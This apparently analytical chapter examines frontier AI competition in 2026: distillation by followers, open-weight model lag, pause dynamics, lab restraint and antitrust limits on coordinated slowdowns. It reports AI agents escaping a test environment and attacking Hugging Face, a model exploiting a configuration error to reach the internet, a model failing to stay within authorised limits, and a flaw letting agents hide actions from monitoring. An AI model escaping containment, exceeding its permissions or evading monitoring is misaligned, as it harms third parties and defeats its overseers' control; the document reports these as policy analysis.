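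Followers copy methods as well as answers. Within months of OpenAI releasing o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers had their own, and some had trained theirs with several times less computing. But leaders can also copy followers, especially followers that publish their models. Epoch AI concludes that copying and distillation mainly help a developer catch up, and that overtaking requires better methods of its own or more computing. Catching up could still make overtaking easier later.

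### Waiting for the cost to fall

A follower that copies nobody can still reach today's frontier by waiting for training costs to fall. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the example of an image classifier with 93% accuracy. Training one cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of almost fourfold a year. Machine-learning chips had been doubling in performance per dollar about every two years, and better algorithms had been halving the computing needed for image recognition about every nine months. Together these rates imply that the cost falls about 3.6-fold a year.

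Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of this trend. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given level of performance. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance, which helps the largest spenders too.

Suppose a leader spends $1 billion on training, a follower spends $100 million, and the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls threefold a year. The follower matches the leader's present model in about 2.1 years, the time it takes for that cost to fall tenfold (3^2.1 is about 10). By then the leader's $1 billion buys what would have cost $10 billion at the start, so the follower is still 2.1 years behind. If the leader doubles its spending every year while the follower's stays the same, after two years the gap has grown to 3.4 years.

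The largest spenders therefore tend to reach new abilities first, including dangerous ones, even as older abilities spread. But Pilz and colleagues write that followers can catch up once a task is nearly solved, as happened with reading handwritten digits, because leaders then gain little from further progress. They add that a leader's advantage grows if it keeps its best methods secret and shrinks if someone publishes a leading model's weights.

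Researchers disagree about how fast costs are falling for language models. In 2024, Epoch AI researchers estimated a decline of about threefold a year, based on models released up to 2023. In December 2025, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) roughly estimated 16-fold to 60-fold a year from newer models. A developer spending a tenth as much as the leader would trail by about 25 months at Epoch's rate, but by only seven to ten months at Scher's.

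Some developers have followed the leaders more quickly than the lower rate can explain. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index in January 2026, compared with 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5, released less than six months earlier. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Moonshot used about an eleventh as much computing to train it, though the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. At the lower rate, threefold a year, the computing needed to match a model would have fallen by only about 40% in that time. Distillation and tuning to the tests may each explain part of the difference. Estimates of algorithmic progress based on models like these can mistakenly include gains from both.

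### How far behind the followers are

In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model had trailed the best model in the world by an average of four months since January. Epoch counted an open model as having caught up with an earlier leader unless that leader was significantly better. If the open model must have the higher score, the average lag rises to six months. The longer figure is consistent with the average gap of 8 points between the best open model and the best overall, because the top score takes about seven months to rise that far.

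For cyberattacks, AISI compared models on 70 short tasks and on longer simulated attacks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI had fewer simulated networks than short tasks, so it treats the result from the longer attack as weaker evidence. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists later results, including one for cyber skills.

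| What the test measured | Period or date of results | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| General ability, Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| Cyber skills, AISI | Models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Cyber skills, AISI | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
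| Furniture assembly, Epoch AI | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Cyber skills, Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

These figures do not show a clear trend. Epoch's estimate of the lag in general ability grew slightly, AISI's estimate for cyber skills shrank, and Epoch's later cyber estimate is near the top of AISI's range. Tuning to public tests inflates open models' scores, and the general index may also understate the gap because leading developers do not always release their best systems.

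The gap also varies by skill. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Ten weeks later, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled leading American models on important general tests. But when AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3 on offensive cyber tasks, it trailed those models by a wide margin, The Decoder reports. Distillation may be one reason, since it can copy only what the stronger model outputs, and closed models often refuse to help with attacks.

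### What the laboratories allege

OpenAI began complaining privately about distillation soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, according to Taipei Times (2026). In February 2026 it told a US House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work and had found new ways around OpenAI's defences.

Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) made the more specific allegation that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributes over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of the largest campaign it had found so far. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute told Congress that Google and xAI had also made accusations. On September 30, OpenAI accused Moonshot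 of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

Moonshot had earlier denied developing its models this way, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. Alibaba had not replied to the state-run Global Times when the paper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). In that article, Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, accuses Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". China's commerce ministry called the American claims groundless in September. According to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), the ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and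 threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

Both sides accept that distillation is common and often legitimate. Anthropic notes that developers routinely distil their own models into smaller ones. The dispute is over distilling another developer's model without permission, and Fortune (2026) discusses how to distinguish illicit copying from normal industry practice.

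Anthropic bases its claims on IP addresses, account records and, for MiniMax, the timing of the company's product plans. Outsiders cannot check most of this evidence because Anthropic has not published the underlying data. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, because it supports export controls on chips and argues that distillation makes those controls look less effective than they are.

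Even if all the figures are accurate, the companies did not benefit equally. Epoch AI assumes about 10,000 tokens per exchange, which would give MiniMax over 100 billion tokens, enough to improve a model considerably. At the same length, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would contain about 1.5 billion tokens, less than half the number DeepSeek used to distil R1 into smaller models. DeepSeek's progress therefore probably did not depend mainly on the exchanges Anthropic detected, although DeepSeek may have had other sources.

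### A pause of twelve months

These followers limit how long the leaders can usefully stop. Suppose all the leading developers form a coalition and pause for twelve months, while outsiders are four months behind. If the outsiders keep their pace, they catch up after four months and are eight months ahead when the pause ends. The coalition has given up a year of progress, and the world's most capable systems arrive only four months later than they would have without the pause.

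In this simple case, a pause cannot delay the frontier by more than the followers' lag. If that lag is four months, a coalition that paused for three years would delay the frontier no longer than one that paused for four months, and would end up 32 months behind the followers.

Outsiders may not be able to keep their pace, however, if part of it comes from copying the leaders. Let a be the speed at which an outsider would advance by its own efforts, as a share of the leaders' normal speed. Suppose copying supplies the rest, and becomes less useful as the gap closes because there is less left to copy. With a usual lag of L months and a current gap of D months,

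speed = a + (1 − a) × D/L.

When the gap D equals its usual size L, the outsider moves as fast as the leaders. Once the leaders stop, the outsider slows down as D shrinks, and it catches up after L × ln(1/a)/(1 − a) months. It then advances at speed a.

| Outsiders' own speed | Months until they draw level, 4-month lag | Delay to the frontier from a 12-month pause | Months until they draw level, 7-month lag | Delay to the frontier from a 12-month pause |
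|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.0 | 4.0 months | 7.0 | 7.0 months |
| 75% | 4.6 | 6.5 months | 8.1 | 9.0 months |
| 50% | 5.5 | 8.8 months | 9.7 | 10.9 months |
| 25% | 7.4 | 10.8 months | 12.9 | 12 months |
| 0% | Never | 12 months | Never | 12 months |

Outsiders that depend on the leaders catch up only slightly later than independent ones, because at first they still have plenty to copy, but their dependence slows the frontier much more after that. Outsiders whose own speed is 50% overtake the coalition only six weeks later than fully independent ones, yet a twelve-month pause delays the frontier by nearly nine months, compared with four if the outsiders are fully independent.

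A coalition could slow outsiders further by switching off its existing systems as well as stopping work on new ones, because outsiders could then no longer collect answers from them. With a four-month lag and a speed of 50% on their own, outsiders would need eight months to catch up instead of 5.5. But the coalition would lose all its income from those systems, and outsiders would keep the answers they had already collected and any weights its members had published.

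At least some followers appear to depend on the leaders. According to Anthropic, when it released a new model during MiniMax's alleged campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly banned his researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted that progress would be slower (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). However, DeepSeek has devised training methods of its own, so it is implausible that its own speed is zero. No published estimate shows where the leading outsiders' own speed falls between 0 and 100%.

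Outsiders could speed up during a pause, because they would gain customers and might get chips that the coalition was no longer using. But the coalition may have unreleased systems well ahead of its public ones. If outsiders are four months behind the public systems and the unreleased ones are three months further ahead, the real gap is seven months.

If one leader protects its model, followers can switch to another. Anthropic says its new safeguards cut distillers' data collection by 90 to 99%. IBTimes UK reports that, according to anonymous sources, DeepSeek and Moonshot then turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, whose defences they considered looser. Nobody has verified this publicly. If it is true, followers can keep copying as long as one leader is easy to copy from, so having more leaders makes it harder to slow them.

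Outsiders are not always less careful than the leaders. Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 while it finished safety work. By mid-October, Epoch AI had ranked GLM-5.3 as the top open-weight model for cyber skills, so the delay lasted weeks.

### Pressure on the leaders from below

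A company that matches last year's best model attracts the many customers who would be satisfied with it. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. Another executive said that use of open models had surged because flagship models were too expensive.

So far the leaders have kept growing anyway. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026) that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the tasks that had taken Anthropic to over $65 billion in annualised revenue. Those two models were only weeks old, so that revenue does not show how many customers will stay with Anthropic once they have these alternatives. Some probably will, whatever the price, because, as Pilz and colleagues point out, a slightly better model can be worth much more in trading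 or litigation, where clients profit by beating someone else.

Cheaper models from developers behind the frontier can still put pressure on frontier developers indirectly, because they limit how long a new model earns a high price. Suppose a model costs $6 billion to develop and earns $1 billion a month above its running costs until a cheap equivalent appears. The developer makes $1 billion if the equivalent appears after seven months, but loses $2 billion if it appears after four.

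A developer in that position might hurry to release its next model so that it always has something followers lack, which would increase the pressure against restraint. It might instead spend less on development because followers would take most of the reward, and that would reduce the pressure. The leaders' spending in 2026 looks more like the first response, although they may simply have expected a larger market.

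Followers add little to the penalty Alder faces for pausing alone. Customers who need the best system can go to the three other leaders on the first day, and those who don't need it may have left already. Followers matter more if all four leaders pause together, because followers could then offer the best systems available within months.

Developers behind the frontier also matter for safety, because an ability that was dangerous last year is usually still dangerous. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. A leader that withholds a model with such abilities gives defenders time to prepare, but only until someone publishes an equivalent model.

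### Tighter races or smaller prizes

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom thought openness mostly beneficial in the short term and saw clear advantages in sharing safety methods. But he worried that sharing source code, scientific results and perhaps information about capabilities would leave developers closer together when advanced AI arrived. A developer with a two-year lead could spend six months on precautions and still finish first, but a two-month lead would be too short for that. Openness could therefore make winning incompatible with any safety measure that takes time.

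Defenders of openness reply that it also makes winning less valuable. If everyone soon has much the same AI model, being first brings a few months of high prices instead of lasting dominance, so developers have less reason to cut corners. In Gan's model, complete and immediate publication removes the race altogether.

Partial openness can both shrink the commercial prize and add rivals, and Gan's formula allows a rough comparison of the two effects. With three labs, each keeps racing until another month of delay would reduce the total hazard by 8.3%. Halving the prize lowers that threshold to about 5.8%, but if openness also brings two more labs to the frontier, the threshold rises back to about 8.2%. So in this model, openness helps if it shrinks the prize a great deal or adds few leaders. The calculation covers only commercial rewards. A government that wants AI for its army may value even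 a short lead, and publishing an older model would not change that.

Supporters of open weights also argue that open models help defenders. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more. Papadatos, of the research organisation SaferAI, considers this overstated, because attackers can change tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. He thinks developers should not publish models with dangerous abilities.

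Rules can also favour developers that publish their weights. The White House's voluntary framework for cyber-risk reviews covers certain closed models but reportedly does not yet cover open ones. Open-weight developers can therefore avoid a delay that their closed rivals accept, even though they cannot withdraw a model if a problem appears later.

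## What AI developers did in 2026 when one of them held back

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each delayed some of their work for safety reasons while rivals kept releasing models. Several chief executives also called for the whole industry to slow down. This period is the closest real parallel so far to Alder's pause, although the companies mainly delayed training, testing and new releases and did not switch off systems already on sale.

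### Pauses and releases

In July about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from a closed environment during a cybersecurity test, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, about 95% of the agents ran an unreleased research model. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company paused the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release for two weeks. OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until August 28.

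On September 20 another OpenAI model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models until October 1, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so the pause lasted at most 11 days. During the pause, the company had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. It also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' September 28 report *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

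Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in mid-September that the company had delayed a model in its Muse series, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

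On November 30 Anthropic announced a longer delay. It had moved its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he might extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", according to Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Anthropic also paused new frontier releases until it could better detect misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the training delay.

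| Date | Restraint | Other developers' moves around the same time |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning for two weeks and delays its largest run | Meta releases Muse Glimmer (August 10), SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6 (August 12), DeepSeek releases a test version of V4 Flash (August 21) |
| Disclosed August 31 | Anthropic halts outside cybersecurity evaluations and pauses riskier training | OpenAI starts rolling out GPT-6 Astra (September 3) |
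| Disclosed September 15 | Meta delays a Muse model | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1 (September 1), OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra |
| Late September to October 1 | OpenAI stops training its most capable models | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 (September 22), Xiaomi releases MiMo-V2.6-Pro (by September 22), Google announces Gemini 4 Argon (September 30) |
| Reported September 28 | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Google releases four Gemini 4 models (mid-October to November 18) |
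| Announced November 30 | Anthropic delays pretraining by at least six weeks and holds back new frontier releases | OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, and Google had released Gemini 4 Neon, earlier in November |

Some rivals compared their new models with those of the companies that had slowed down. SpaceXAI claimed that Grok 4.6 was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to 9to5Mac's *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6* (2026). DeepSeek challenged Anthropic in a similar way, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Unveils Test Model to Rival Anthropic's Opus 4.8* (2026). Xiaomi claimed to have passed Z.ai and Moonshot among open-weight developers, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026).

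These releases were probably not responses to the pauses. A new model takes months to train and test, and Grok 4.6 came out six days before OpenAI publicly described its two-week pause. A developer that wanted to exploit a rival's pause would more likely rent extra computing power or bring forward its next training run, and outsiders would not see either move for some time.

The companies that held back were also releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 the day after disclosing its summer pauses. OpenAI had GPT-6.2 on the market less than eight weeks after news broke that it had shelved GPT-6.1. If developers were classified as restrained or unrestrained, both companies would therefore change category from one month to the next.

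### Looking for a penalty

If the pauses were costly, the cost might appear in model rankings, revenue, investment, customers or staff.

OpenAI's best model was level with Anthropic's on the Intelligence Index in September. By November 19 it was three points behind, although the two companies were level on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, as the blogger Zvi notes in *AI #195*. OpenAI may have fallen slightly behind because it shelved GPT-6.1, or the gap could be chance.

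The effect would be hard to detect. OpenAI's two training pauses add up to at most 25 days. At the recent pace of Epoch's index, a developer that lost 25 days of progress would fall behind by about one point, which is well within the index's margin of error. Even Anthropic's six-week delay would put it only about 1.6 points behind.

The reported revenue figures show no penalty for OpenAI's restraint. Its annualised revenue was over $40 billion in mid-August, according to *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (The Business Times, 2026), and close to $70 billion by late September, according to Axios. If both figures are right, revenue rose by roughly 75% in less than seven weeks, which included most of the period of restraint. But Axios relied on unnamed sources, and the two reports may define revenue differently. OpenAI also launched GPT-6 Astra during those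 weeks, which could have hidden any loss from the pauses.

Investors did not visibly turn away either. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on September 29 that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, compared with $852 billion in March, though this does not show that investors accepted those terms. Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time on November 19, according to Zvi, and announced its delay eleven days later. It now has more shareholders who could object to another delay, and Holland & Knight include directors' duties to shareholders among the legal risks of slowing down.

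Customers had little reason to leave during the training pauses, because they could keep using the models they already had. Alder's customers, by contrast, lost their system on the first day. A training pause hurts the developer later, when its next model comes out late, and by then many other things have also affected sales.

Staff may do the opposite of what the theory of selection predicts. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September partly because, he said, people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* describes his departure as adding to public alarm. One resignation is weak evidence, but more than 1,200 employees of leading developers also signed a public statement about slowing down. If many researchers feel this way, a developer could lose staff by being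 too reckless as well as by being too cautious.

These pauses don't show that a company can hold back without losing much to its competitors. They were short and affected only part of each company's work. OpenAI and Anthropic held back during some of the same weeks, so neither could take full advantage of the other's pause. OpenAI had also just lost control of its agents, and a company in that position might lose more customers and face more regulation by carrying on than by stopping. Alder's only problem is some deleted logs, so it may have less to lose by carrying on.

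The short pause in training did help OpenAI find previously unknown flaws in its defences. Earlier in the year, a pilot review by the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had also found weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when they published their findings in October.

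### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals were doing. It dropped that promise in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

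A policy of this kind makes restraint depend on how many developers are at the frontier. The leader's advantage tends to shrink as that number grows, as in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues. A company that pauses only when it is well ahead would then have fewer chances to pause, even if no rival had become more aggressive. Anthropic's November delay is consistent with the policy, since its newest model led the Intelligence Index by three points at the time. But that is a small lead, and Anthropic decides for itself what counts as significant.

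In June Anthropic described a second condition for holding back, saying it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and could prove it. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) examines the offer. Anthropic wanted several well-funded developers in more than one country to stop on the same terms. They would also have to agree in advance on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, another developer would take the lead.

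Even sincere offers like this can fail to produce a pause, because each developer may continue while it waits for proof that the others have stopped. The problem is worse if "at or near the frontier" means within six months of the best model, because six or seven developers would then have to stop, including Moonshot and probably Z.ai. A three-month cutoff would include fewer developers, but one that was excluded might catch up during the pause.

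In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published a letter asking all developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but Felstead points out that no developer paused, and suggests that none could be confident the others would follow.

*Pacing the Frontier*, a more modest statement published on July 28, 2026, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary. Its signatories included Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao (Fortune, 2026). Unlike most people who signed the 2023 letter, these signatories could directly affect what leading developers do. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, went further, calling for a coordinated slowdown and comparing rapid AI self-improvement to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

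On September 12 Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". Holland & Knight describe its three proposals:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Independent organisations such as METR would get lasting access to a developer's systems and training, much as bank supervisors work inside large banks. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for its rivals.
- **Coordination among companies in democratic countries.** A model that passed a set level of capability, such as breaking into software on its own, would need to meet particular safety standards before its developer went further. Companies might also limit computing power, the design of training runs or the use of AI to improve AI.
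- **Global coordination.** Governments outside the democratic world would join, with inspections to check that everyone complied.

Embedded evaluators can work at a single company, so that proposal hardly depends on the number of developers. By Fudenberg and Koh's reasoning, they would also make the other proposals more practical, because rivals would learn sooner if someone broke an agreement. Coordination among democratic countries would leave out Chinese developers, which Amodei thinks are rarely more than six to twelve months behind.

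*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, endorsed versions of the idea within hours. Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, and Musk posted "Dario is right" (ANI, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, 2026). Zuckerberg, by contrast, implied that the industry did not need to slow down together and pointed to Meta's own delay as the alternative.

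Each company's position in the race does not fully explain these replies. A slowdown tends to preserve the existing order, which favors the leaders over a company like Meta that is trying to catch up, but SpaceXAI was also behind and Musk supported the idea. Agreeing with an essay also doesn't commit a company to anything. Altman's promise is easier to check, and by mid-November OpenAI had brought in evaluators whom Zvi describes as "somewhat embedded".

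Google's conduct shows how little an endorsement commits a company to. In September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their own successors, according to Freedom Bunker. Google then released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks. This broke no promise, because Hassabis had not agreed to a particular pace.

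### A limit on self-improvement

In his November essay, Amodei shifted his focus from voluntary pacing to legislation. Anthropic had begun to wait 14 days after training a model that advanced the frontier before using it to work on future models, except for safety research. Amodei wanted Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an expert agency could extend.

Such a rule would slow a developer more if it trained new leading models more often. If a developer trains one every 120 days, a 14-day wait keeps each new model out of capability research for about 12% of the time before the next one replaces it. A wait of 60 to 90 days keeps it out for 50% to 75% of that time. The developer could still use its previous model during the wait, so it would lose less speed than these percentages suggest.

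Amodei called Anthropic's six-week training delay "very substantial", since leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead, or about a quarter of a six-month lead.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that the plan would put too much trust in the officials who controlled AI development. He also argued that leading companies would help write rules that only they could afford to follow, which would keep newcomers out. If he is right, a speed limit could affect the number of developers as well as their behaviour. People who think fewer developers would be safer might accept this, but they would have to explain why the remaining companies deserved protection from new competitors.

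### The White House accord and talks with China

On September 29, President Trump and six companies signed an accord on AI safety. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). All except the chip designer Nvidia develop frontier models. No Chinese company signed.

The signatories promised to monitor what their systems can do, set up internal safety teams, work with outside auditors and create an independent committee to oversee the teams. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that the teams and auditors must be in place by the end of the year, and that the committee should meet by January 31, 2027. A federal body called the Super Intelligence Force coordinates the government's side. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) describes its creation.

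Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. It also doesn't limit how fast signatories develop AI, which is why Gan expects it to do little about racing. Auditors might still help if the companies later agreed to slow down, because they would already know how each company trains and tests its models.

The United States and China announced a separate arrangement on September 25, after Trump met Xi Jinping. It consists of a channel for reporting AI incidents and a series of talks. The United States calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. China called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The two governments planned to hold their next exchange by November.

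If two governments negotiate, six or seven developers in two countries do not have to negotiate with each other. Competition law is also no obstacle, because it restricts companies and not treaties. But an incident channel works only if each government reports its own failures, and neither government has accepted a limit on how quickly its companies may advance. Trump has repeatedly said he will not slow American development.

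### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Suppose Alder and its three rivals sign a contract to stop training new models for six months. Customers then have to wait longer for a better product, whichever company they buy from. To a competition lawyer, the contract resembles a cartel's agreement to limit output.

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually apply the "rule of reason", under which they weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But they treat a few kinds of agreement, including those between competitors to fix prices or limit output, as illegal "per se", without considering the reasons for them. The court's choice of approach would probably decide a case about an agreement to pause. If the court classified the pause as a simple limit on output, a good safety argument would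 be unlikely to make it legal.

A safety justification might not help much under the rule of reason either. In 1978 an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected the argument because it contradicted the basic policy of the Sherman Act, in which Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a carefully monitored AI pause, since a catastrophe would hurt many people who never bought or sold an AI product. A company that joined such a pause would risk years of litigation before learning whether a court agreed.

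A good political cause is not a defence either. Holland & Knight cite a 1990 case about lawyers in Washington, D.C., who refused to represent poor defendants until the city paid higher fees. The Supreme Court held that their boycott was illegal per se, even though they wanted a change in the law and many people sympathised with them. Companies may lobby together for a law that would slow them all down, but they may not agree to slow down as a way of getting that law passed.

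Felstead uses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett to show how the risk depends on a pause's design. Under the scheme, developers test their models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. They resume once someone has investigated the danger and brought it below an agreed threshold.

| Form of the pause | Legal risk in the United States | Likely effect |
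|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides alone, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement | Weak, because rivals may continue |
| Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which can order a pause | Intermediate, because one company's failed test stops another company's work | Stronger, if the auditor covers all close rivals |
| Developers promise each other to pause | High, with a risk of per se illegality | Potentially strong, with monitoring and penalties |
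| A law requires all of them to pause | Low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy | Strong within the country's borders |

The features that would make a pause last would also make it easier to prosecute. Cartels that monitored their members and had schemes for correcting imbalances tended to survive longer. A written agreement among AI developers on who must stop, how to check compliance and what happens to violators would help them keep to it, but would also prove to a court that the agreement existed.

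European Union law is similar. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, and it specifically mentions limits on technical development. *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* (Loupia, 2026) compares the AI proposals with a European case against carmakers. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the agreement. The case shows that an agreement about technology can break competition law even when the companies haven't fixed prices. It also shows how competitors can use a shared safety standard to keep each other from exceeding it.

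The EU allows some agreements that restrict competition. Under Article 101(3), an agreement must bring economic or technical progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, contain no unnecessary restrictions and leave substantial competition in place. In 1999 the Commission used this exception to approve an agreement among washing-machine makers to stop producing their least efficient models. The makers covered nearly the whole European market, but they still competed on price, quality and brand. A pact to withhold one dangerous kind of AI system might resemble that case if developers kept competing in everything else. A general halt to frontier training would be much harder to justify under the exception.

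### Exemptions and safe harbours

In the United States, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects some cooperation between competitors. Courts must judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason, which means weighing their effects on competition rather than treating them as automatically illegal. Ventures that register also face limited damages. The law firm Holland & Knight considers the act only partial protection for pacing agreements. Four developers could probably use it to protect a joint safety research laboratory, but it was not designed to protect a promise to do less research.

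The Defense Production Act gives companies a stronger defence when they carry out a voluntary agreement under government supervision. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to let competitors coordinate the supply of medical equipment. Applying it to AI would require an administration that wanted companies to slow down.

Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue a waiver "for certain kinds of safety conversations". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes AI companies approaching Congress and regulators about a broader exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. But OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and needed no waiver to talk about it.

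These positions are easier to reconcile if sharing information is treated separately from coordinating a slowdown. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which both enforce competition law, said that companies could usually exchange technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests that similar guidance could cover dangerous flaws, misuse and defensive methods in AI. Release dates, training spending and the pace of development are closer to the decisions on which companies compete, so the 2014 statement gives companies much less reassurance about coordinating on these matters.

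Officials were generally unwilling to go further. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson said on September 15 that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He said he was giving his personal opinion, and he thought the combination could protect leading companies from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, believed existing law could accommodate safety work and invited developers to bring him specific concerns. His department was also considering new guidance.

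Companies lack a general guide to what is allowed. The two agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and asked for public comments on a replacement in early 2026. They had not issued one by the summer, according to AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*.

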